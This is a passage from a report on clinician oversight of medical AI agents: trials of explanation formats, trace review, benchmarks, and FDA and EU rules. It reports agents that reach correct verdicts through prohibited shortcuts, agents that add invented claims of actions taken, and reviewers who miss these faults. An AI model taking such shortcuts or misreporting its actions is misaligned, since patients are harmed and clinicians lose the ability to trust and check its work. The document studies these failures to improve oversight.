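The list may have led to poor results because five named diagnoses look complete, so radiologists stop considering others. Length alone does not explain the results, since the lists averaged 209 words and the step-by-step explanations 189. The model was wrong on different cases in different formats, so some of the difference in results may come from the cases. Radiologists who would have made the same mistake alone also count as having followed the model.

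Giving doctors a language model without any particular form of explanation may not help much. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned physicians to work with or without one. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 participants' median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In Spitzer's trial, too, the model was more accurate than any group of radiologists. In both trials, doctors rejected some good advice and accepted some bad advice, and an explanation could help with either.

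### Reviewing AI advice in practice

Most of these experiments used written cases, and doctors may behave differently with real patients. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports on 16 primary care clinics in Kenya that had built a language model into their medical records. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 encounters from mid-2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them. Although the clinicians had the final say over every note, 67 such recommendations appeared in their final notes.

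Clinicians also ignored a lot of good advice. In 62% of encounters, they did not change their notes after seeing the model's output. When they did use it, the benefits could be large. In 118 encounters, the final notes fully removed a risk present in the clinician's first version. Because the study had no comparison group, some of the 67 harmful entries might have appeared anyway. The study also did not vary what clinicians saw about the model's reasons.

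*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports contrary evidence from a randomised trial of a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist. Researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's help from the notes of those who had not. It did little better than chance, and the researchers took this as compelling evidence that doctors were not simply copying the chatbot. The result rules out a large, consistent change in how the doctors wrote. It would not reveal a handful of copied harmful recommendations like those in Kenya, because so few among many ordinary notes would leave no pattern for a classifier to find.

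In 2025, Google researchers tested physician oversight of g-AMIE, a diagnostic agent that interviews patients by text but may not give them individual medical advice. It writes up the case and proposes a diagnosis, a management plan and a message to the patient. A primary care physician then edits and approves these in a separate interface. In a randomised study with patient actors and 60 scenarios, g-AMIE took better histories and made better proposals than nurse practitioners, physician assistants and physicians who worked under the same restriction. Reviewing its work took physicians less time than conducting a full consultation themselves.

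The g-AMIE study is closer to how a hospital would use an agent than a quiz with images is. But it compared g-AMIE with human clinicians doing the same intake, and did not vary how much the supervising physicians could see about how g-AMIE reached its proposals. It therefore cannot show whether a process explanation would have helped them find g-AMIE's mistakes.

### What the steps reveal that the answer does not

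Most experiments on whole traces have used language models as reviewers. These experiments show which faults are visible in a trace, but a human reviewer might still overlook them.

In the airline experiment by Chaduvula and colleagues, a GPT-5 judge checked the trace of each customer-service run for six kinds of fault without being told whether the run had succeeded. The most informative fault was inconsistent state tracking, where the agent's information about the situation no longer matches the facts. A clinical agent would make this mistake if it retrieved a new creatinine result but kept using the clearance calculated from the old one.

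The judge found state-tracking faults in 52.6% of the failed runs and 19.4% of the successful ones, so they were 2.7 times as common in failures. Runs with these faults succeeded 37.5% of the time, and runs without them 73.5%. These percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although the paper elsewhere counts 22 failures and 28 successes. With so few runs, an approximate 95% interval for the ratio is 1.2 to 6.3. In a second set of web-browsing tasks, the faults were no more common in failures, but only 2 of those 33 runs succeeded.

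Some faults did not predict failure. Tool-call mistakes were more common in successful airline runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%), perhaps because agents recovered from them or because agents that attempted more also made more small errors. A reviewer who rejected every run with a visible mistake would reject many successful runs.

SHAP could not locate the fault in a given run, but the comparison was uneven because the simple model behind the SHAP scores received only six yes-or-no labels per run and no information about individual steps. The experiment shows that a summary of a run is a poor substitute for the run itself. It did not test attribution, or any other internal method, on the language model that made the decisions. No human checked the judge's labels, and none of the tasks were clinical.

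Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, avoided uncertain labels by planting the faults himself. He built a simulated customer-support desk where a fixed script handles each refund request correctly, then altered one step at a time. In 200 of the 300 faulty runs, the final reply to the customer was identical to the reply in the correct run. One such fault was issuing the right refund without checking that the customer was eligible. The clinical equivalent would be an agent that recommends the correct dose of enoxaparin without looking up the patient's kidney function, an omission that could harm another patient.

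A mid-sized open model that saw only the request and the reply flagged more than half of these 200 faulty runs, but it flagged the original, correct versions just as often because the text it saw was the same in both. When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of 100 correct runs.

The same problem arises in studies of clinicians. A pharmacist who sends back half of an agent's recommendations at random will catch about half of its errors. Researchers can't tell whether she is detecting errors unless they also know how many correct recommendations she sent back.

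Access to the steps was not enough by itself. When Mohammadi showed the model every step but asked it only whether the reply was acceptable, the difference between its flag rates fell from 1.00 to 0.69. The model also tended to overlook the reply when checking the steps. In one type of fault, the script did everything correctly but then added an invented sentence, such as a promise that it had cancelled a subscription. The step-checking model caught one of the four invented sentences every time, but the other three only once in 42 attempts. A clinician who focuses on an agent's searches and calculations could likewise miss an unsupported sentence in the final recommendation.

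Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Mohammadi let a language model handle 60 requests itself, and a rule-based checker found faults in 13 runs. In each of these, the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of the 13 faulty runs, and 4 of the 47 that the checker had passed. The judge given only the reply flagged 11 of the 13, but also 18 of the 47.

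### Right verdicts from bad investigations

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to hospital records. Its 750 cases are based on real, de-identified patients. In each case, an agent has to search a patient's record to answer an audit question, and may answer yes, no, that data are missing, or that the evidence is medically ambiguous. Clinicians listed required steps and prohibited shortcuts for each of the 25 question types.

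One question for the agent is whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours after a CT scan. The agent has to establish the patient's normal creatinine and look for a rise of at least 0.3 mg/dL, or to at least 1.5 times that level. It must also count the 48 hours from the scan itself, not from when a doctor ordered it. Suppose the order was at 9 a.m., the scan was at 3 p.m., and the creatinine was already high at noon. An agent that used the order time would count the noon result as a change after the scan. If a result after the scan also qualified, the agent's answer of yes would still be correct, and a reviewer who saw only the answer would have no reason to object.

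The 16 systems tested, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, gave the right verdict in 65.3% to 76.1% of cases. When Chatrath and colleagues also required agents to avoid prohibited shortcuts, scores fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points and the ranking changed. For the worst-affected system, about one in five correct verdicts involved a prohibited shortcut. This matters to a hospital choosing an agent because a shortcut that works on one patient can fail on another.

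The language model GPT-5.5 graded the investigations, although it was one of the systems under test. It was also one of the three language models whose answers were combined to produce the reference verdicts. Clinicians reviewed 75 of the cases by reading the three models' reports, without searching the records themselves. At least two models had agreed in 70 of those cases, and the clinicians' verdicts matched the reference in 64 of them. In the other six, the clinician chose the third model's verdict.

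Chatrath and colleagues take this as a sign that the models covered the range of expert opinion. It may also reflect what the clinicians were shown. If all three models had missed the same note, no report would have mentioned it, and a clinician who relied on the reports would have missed it too. Similarly, anyone who reviews an agent by reading its trace would miss a note that the agent missed.

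### The cost of reading a trace

Clinicians may not have time to read explanations. In Spitzer's trial, the step-by-step explanations were about 126 words longer than the diagnoses alone, which adds about half a minute of reading. An agent's trace can be far longer. CliniCARE-Bench's automated judge takes up to about 500,000 characters at once and splits anything longer into parts. A person would need between five and six hours to read that much, assuming roughly six characters per word and 240 words per minute.

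Even a short trace is expensive if errors are rare. If reading it takes t minutes, a fraction e of recommendations are wrong, and the trace raises the chance of catching an error by g, then

minutes per extra error caught = t ÷ (e × g)

With invented values of two minutes, 5% and 20 percentage points, this comes to 200 minutes. If software first picked out recommendations with a warning sign, such as a patient weight recorded more than a month ago, and a quarter of those were wrong, the time would fall to 40 minutes. The reviewer would miss errors without a warning sign, so the hospital would still need to check a sample of the other recommendations.

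How much review an agent needs also depends on how easily its errors can be singled out. A companion paper, *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), used the same 750 cases to estimate how many verdicts a hospital would have to send to a clinician to reach a chosen level of reliability. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76%, the hospital would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's verdicts (294 cases) but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's (222 cases). The estimate is based on saved runs and assumptions about the reviewers, so it does not include the time clinicians would actually spend or the errors they would miss.

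*The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) notes that standard evaluations of medical AI leave out the work people do to catch its errors. The paper cites an analysis in which 83% of evaluations of AI agents assessed technical correctness, 30% looked at human factors and 5% followed a system over time.

A detailed record could also make reviewers too confident. A doctor who sees 30 orderly searches may assume the agent was thorough and not check whether it looked for a recent bleed. None of the trials described here tested this with agent traces. The nearest evidence comes from radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses and followed most of the wrong ones, perhaps because the list looked complete.

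The risk may grow as clinicians get used to agents. In trials, the AI is often wrong (30% of the later suggestions in Dratsch's experiment were), so participants have reason to stay alert. A pharmacist who has approved 200 correct doses in a row has less reason to open the next trace. Kantor adds that today's clinicians learned their skills before AI was widespread, but future clinicians may have to supervise agents doing work they never learned to do themselves.

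### A trial that would compare the two kinds of explanation

None of the trials above gave the same clinicians both a process explanation and an internal one. A trial that did could show each clinician an agent's recommendations in four forms, each for different patients: alone, with the agent's tool log, with an internal explanation, and with both. Researchers would plant faults that one kind of explanation should make easier to catch than the other.

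| Planted fault | What the tool log shows | What an internal explanation could show |
|---|---|---|
| The agent calculates a dose from an old weight | The date of the weight | That the weight affected the dose, but not that it is out of date |
| One word in a referral letter leads the agent to dismiss a swollen calf | The letter and the calf measurements | That the word changed the recommendation |
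| The agent agrees with the doctor because she suggested the diagnosis | Searches that look normal | That her suggestion produced the agreement |

If supporters of process explanations are right, the log should help reviewers most with the old-weight fault, and internal explanations should add little that a careful reader could not get from the chart. If supporters of internal explanations are right, internal explanations should help with the other two faults, where the log looks sound.

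Each case would need a correct version and a faulty one, as in Mohammadi's experiment, and no clinician would see both. To test internal explanations, the researchers would need an open model and would have to confirm each explanation by intervening on the model. Because current methods often fail, this would test internal explanations at their best. If clinicians did no better with accurate explanations, there would be little point in producing them faster. The researchers should also include a rerun of the case without the doctor's suggestion, which might reveal the third fault just as well with far fewer resources.

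The main outcome would be D, because a condition that merely made clinicians more suspicious would raise the number of errors caught without improving their judgement. Suppose clinicians reject 60% of wrong recommendations in one condition and 75% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need this many reviews of faulty outputs in each condition:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 150

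If each clinician reviewed 60 cases, 12 of them faulty, each of the four main conditions would include three faulty cases per person, one of each type. The study would need 50 clinicians, or somewhat more because decisions by the same person tend to be similar. Testing each type of fault separately would require about 150 clinicians, and adding the rerun condition would increase both numbers. The researchers would also record the time spent on each case and ask clinicians about helpfulness and trust to see whether their answers are related to D.

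Clinicians in the trial should be free to leave the explanation unopened, as they would be at work. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which physicians received either erroneous or error-free advice and could likewise choose whether to use the model. A further group could get a brief prompt to check the output instead of an explanation. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out a protocol for testing similar prompts. If a one-line reminder to check the patient's weight caught as many dosing errors as the full log, a hospital could stop asking its pharmacists to read the log.

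## What the law asks a clinician to be able to review

A hospital might have legal reasons to choose an agent that keeps a full log, even if a one-line reminder worked as well. In the United States, what a clinician can review helps determine whether software counts as a medical device. In the European Union, makers of high-risk AI systems must build in logs and human oversight, and some patients can demand an explanation. These duties fall mainly on the companies that make agents and the hospitals that use them, not on individual clinicians.

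### The American test

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision support software. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from devices, such as an ECG waveform.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
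3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations.
4. Its maker intends it to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

A maker can still sell software that fails a criterion, but the FDA may then require evidence, largely from testing, that it is safe and effective. A company may avoid this federal review if clinicians can check its product for themselves.

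### What "basis" covers

The agency's current interpretation is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance dated January 29 that replaced a version issued on January 6. The guidance is not binding, and makers may meet the fourth criterion in other ways. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling tell the professional:

- what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients
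- what information it needs, how to obtain it and how good it must be
- how the maker developed and validated the algorithm, including the data behind it and the results of clinical studies
- relevant facts about this patient, including any missing or unexpected inputs

The third item is mostly validation data. The fourth calls for something like a process explanation, and the FDA adds that professionals benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the record to a guideline's criteria. A raw trace would show this poorly, because the agency wants makers to put the most relevant information first and avoid overload. Makers cannot excuse a missing explanation by saying that the software is complex or proprietary. Nothing on the list requires them to explain a neural network's circuits.

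One of the FDA's examples shows that validation data alone is not enough. The software reads a patient's record, including her latest mammogram report, and lists follow-up options. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and provides a summary of its performance. The FDA would still treat it as a device, for three reasons. The maker does not adequately disclose which information the software considers. The maker gives no details about the independence of the development and validation data or the mix of patients in them. It offers nothing to help the doctor understand "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

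The last reason comes closest to requiring an internal explanation. A chart of SHAP scores might be enough for a conventional risk model, but an honest answer for a language model could require the intervention experiments described earlier.

The "basis" for a recommendation could mean the facts that justify it or the facts that produced it. MYCIN displayed the rule it had applied, so the distinction hardly mattered for that program. But if an agent copies a dose from a discharge letter and cites the creatinine clearance, a pharmacist could find that the clearance justifies the dose even though the recommendation came mainly from the letter.

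The statute's stated purpose favours the first meaning. Congress wanted professionals not to rely primarily on the software, and a pharmacist who recalculates the dose is relying on her own judgement, whatever caused the model's output. This reading works less well when there is nothing to recalculate. A doctor who asks an agent whether a headache is a migraine can check that the warning signs are absent, but she can't review how much her suggesting migraine influenced the agent's answer.

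### Time-critical use

In the FDA's view, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device, no matter how good its explanation is, and so is software that estimates the likelihood of digoxin poisoning and indicates an antidote for high-risk patients. The agency also distinguishes a prediction of a heart attack or stroke in the next 24 hours from a longer-term estimate of the same risk.

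The FDA changed its reason for this treatment in January 2026. According to the National Law Review, the agency's January 6 version removed most of the language under which time-critical software automatically failed the third criterion, and made urgency part of the fourth. The January 29 version corrected a leftover reference. The FDA now bases its position on automation bias, which it says increases when users have too little time to consider other information. It also takes into account how much of the task the software automates, but sets no threshold.

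However, the test is based on the maker's intended use rather than the reviewer's actual working conditions. In the FDA's examples that pass, the decision is not time-critical and the maker expects the professional to have "sufficient time and training". A pharmacist with forty prescriptions to approve may not have the time or inclination to open each log. The agency says some developers may need usability testing to show they meet the criterion, but it does not specify how many errors reviewers must catch.

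### Where agents fall

The main text of the guidance does not mention AI agents, so a maker has to apply the criteria to each function. Agents that read images fail the first criterion however clearly they show their steps, so ReasonAgent, which describes retinal scans, and CBM-RAG, which interprets chest X-rays, would be devices in the United States. An agent that only summarised a radiologist's written findings could qualify for the exemption.

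The third criterion is harder to meet for agents that give a single answer. The FDA accepts a list of options, even a ranked one, but considers a specific diagnosis or treatment a directive. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules. This allowance does not cover a specific diagnosis unless the information behind it can be traced to well-understood and accepted sources. An agent that answers from its model's training, without retrieving anything, would have difficulty meeting that condition.

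In August 2026, FDA asked for comments on a separate approach to generative AI. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper, not guidance, and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. It ranks software by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. The law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that some agents may be devices and others not, depending on what they do, but that FDA's paper does not define the boundary.

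Another law firm's summary, Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), identifies features that make agents hard to classify. Agents act in several steps, use outside tools and may leave fewer opportunities for human review. Their answers can also become more directive as a conversation goes on. An agent might begin by summarising guidance on blood thinners, which looks exempt, and end by telling a doctor which dose to give.

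The evidence under discussion is mostly validation. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, lists ten kinds of ability that makers might have to test. One covers dosing by weight and kidney function and detecting implausible values. Another, for agents, covers recognising tool errors and stopping for human approval before an irreversible action. The list does not include an account of the model's internals.

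Developers of the underlying models could also give the FDA confidential information about their training data and known failures, which device makers could then cite in their applications. This might help a company obtain clearance, but it would not help its software meet the independent-review test, since the clinician would not see that information.

The consultancy Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared a narrow language-model function, made by UpDoc, for use under a clinician's supervision. Innolitics describes the function as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol. A reviewer can therefore check the written protocol.

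Formal rules for generative AI are still some way off. The FDA received hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*), and drafting guidance is among its top priorities for fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig" in the meantime.

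### Disclosure rules for health records software

A second set of American rules covers software that a hospital gets with its electronic records system. In January 2024, ONC (2024), the federal office that certifies these systems, issued new requirements for "decision support interventions". Under these requirements, developers of certified systems who supply predictive tools, including AI, must provide "detailed source attribute information" about each tool (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*, 2026).

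The office calls these disclosures AI model cards, and the California Attorney General (2026) compares them to a nutrition label. They describe for hospitals how a developer built, trained and validated a tool. Validation data and documentation would satisfy most of this duty, but a log of one patient's case would not, because the disclosures cover the tool and not its individual recommendations. The rules have a large gap because they apply only to tools that developers supply as part of certified systems. A hospital that built its own dosing agent would not have to provide a model card.

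The disclosures may not last, because on December 29, 2025, the office proposed removing the model card requirements entirely (ASTP/ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). It argued that they had not demonstrated clinical utility (Reed Smith, *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*). Comments closed in February 2026, and the proposal was still not final in late March, when Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification* advised developers to keep their existing disclosures. Removal would take effect on the day the office publishes a final rule (Holland & Knight, 2026), so a hospital that relies on a model card should check whether the rule is final.

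### The European Union's AI Act

Europe has no equivalent of the American exemption for software that explains its output. Its medical device rules generally require an outside body to assess software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The AI Act classes AI systems that need this assessment as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists some other high-risk uses, including the triage of emergency patients.

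A 2026 amending law, the Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products, such as medical devices. The later date would apply to most clinical agents.

The table shows the four articles that matter most for clinical review. In the Act's terms, the maker is the "provider" and the hospital is the "deployer".

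| Article | Operative words | Who must comply | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | "automatic recording of events (logs)" | The maker | A process record |
| 13 | "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" | The maker | Instructions and validation data, with a description of any explanation features |
| 14 | "effectively overseen by natural persons" | The maker designs for oversight; the hospital assigns competent staff | A usable process record, with evidence that staff can detect problems |
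| 86 | "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" | The hospital | A short account of how staff used the output and the main elements of the decision |

Article 12 is the easiest for an agent to meet because its harness already logs tool calls. But the article requires logs for identifying risks and monitoring the system, which is a different purpose from helping a pharmacist review one dose. The Act specifies minimum log contents in detail only for certain biometric systems, so a medical agent might comply by recording times, errors and software versions without keeping every passage it retrieved. Hospitals must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

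Under Article 13, the maker's instructions must state the system's accuracy and its known limitations. They must also describe its ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable", which seems to exempt agents without that ability. The article still requires enough transparency for the hospital to interpret the output, so providing only a recommendation and an accuracy figure would be risky.

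Article 14 is the most demanding because it concerns what people can do with the information. Staff must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. The Act refers to the interpretation tools "available", which suggests that makers need not invent new ones. A trial showing that staff rejected wrong recommendations and accepted right ones would be much stronger evidence of effective oversight than a log they could open but never used, although the article does not require a trial.

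Article 86 gives rights to patients, not clinicians. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that a person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, even when a human made the decision using the system's output. But it applies only to the uses listed in Annex III. A patient could use it to demand an explanation of how an emergency department's AI affected her place in the queue, but not to ask about an enoxaparin dose.

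### The procedure and principles "actually applied"

Data protection law may fill part of that gap. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found the customer's finances inadequate. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the court had to interpret that phrase.

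The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their personal data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. A company that considers the information a trade secret must submit it to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

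If this standard applied to a clinical agent, the hospital could not satisfy it by printing the trace or publishing the model's parameters. It could instead tell the patient that the agent had used her weight and creatinine to estimate her kidney function, and that a clearance below 30 would have led to a lower dose. The hospital would have to be sure that this explanation was true. If the agent had copied the dose from a discharge letter, the explanation would not describe the principles "actually applied", even if it sounded sensible.

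This is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring a faithful explanation, but it does not require the hospital to look inside the model. Rerunning the case with a different clearance value would test the claim directly and produce the kind of statement the court had in mind.

The ruling probably does not apply to most clinical agents, because the right it interprets is tied to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A pharmacist who checks the dose and can change it makes the decision herself. But in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the same court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. A hospital whose staff approve nearly every recommendation without reading it could struggle to distinguish its practice from the lender's. The court has not said how much review a clinician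 must do.

### One agent under both systems

The pharmacist can see the full tool log of the enoxaparin agent that used an outdated weight, but the agent's language model belongs to another company, which does not disclose the model's parameters or training data.

In the United States, the agent meets the first two criteria because a single creatinine result is medical information, not a signal or pattern. Whether it meets the third may depend on the patient. The guidance supported only the standard dose when the agent used this patient's outdated weight, but her real weight puts her clearance so close to the threshold that either dose is defensible. Recommending just one therefore looks more like a directive. The maker could reduce this risk by having the agent present both doses and explain the difference between them.

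For the fourth criterion, the visible steps would provide most of the facts about the patient. The agent should also flag that the recorded weight is 14 months old, since the FDA wants software to report unexpected inputs and makers to state data quality requirements. The bigger gap is in the description of the algorithm, because the agency recommends telling professionals about the data the algorithm relied on, and the maker cannot describe a training set it has never seen. The maker might argue that the agent's recommendation relies on the guidance and formula it used, not on the training data. That argument is good for the calculation but weaker for the agent's choice of what to search for. The legal difficulty with a closed model is therefore more likely to come from missing documentation than from the lack of a circuit-level explanation.

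In Europe, the same agent would be a high-risk system from August 2028. Its tool log should satisfy Article 12. To meet Article 13, the maker would need test results and clear instructions, and a hospital would need trained staff with the authority to overrule the agent. If a pharmacist had properly reviewed a patient's dose, the patient would have no right to an explanation under Article 86 or the ruling in C-203/22, though national law on informed consent might still entitle her to one from her doctor.

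### Unsettled questions

No American court or agency has yet had to decide whether the "basis" for an agent's recommendation includes what caused the agent to produce it. If the FDA decides that it does, many language-model agents could fail the fourth criterion, because their makers cannot reliably identify the variables that influenced a particular answer. If the FDA decides that it doesn't, a maker could meet the criterion by attaching sound reasons to a recommendation that the model reached some other way. That is tolerable for a dose that a pharmacist can recalculate. But for a diagnosis that depends on weighing the evidence, the doctor would have an explanation she cannot fully check, from a product that the FDA has not reviewed.

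An agent's description can also become inaccurate when the underlying model changes. A maker might describe its agent accurately and validate it in March, then find in June that the vendor has replaced the model. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks how makers should detect and evaluate such changes. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks that some of the FDA's ideas for monitoring products already on sale may require new legal authority. If an agent is exempt, device monitoring would not apply to it, so the hospital might be the first to notice that the agent's description is no longer accurate.

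The European duties could change before they apply. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act where the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly. If the proposal becomes law, makers of clinical agents would face requirements like those in Articles 12 to 14 only where the Commission adds them to the medical device rules.
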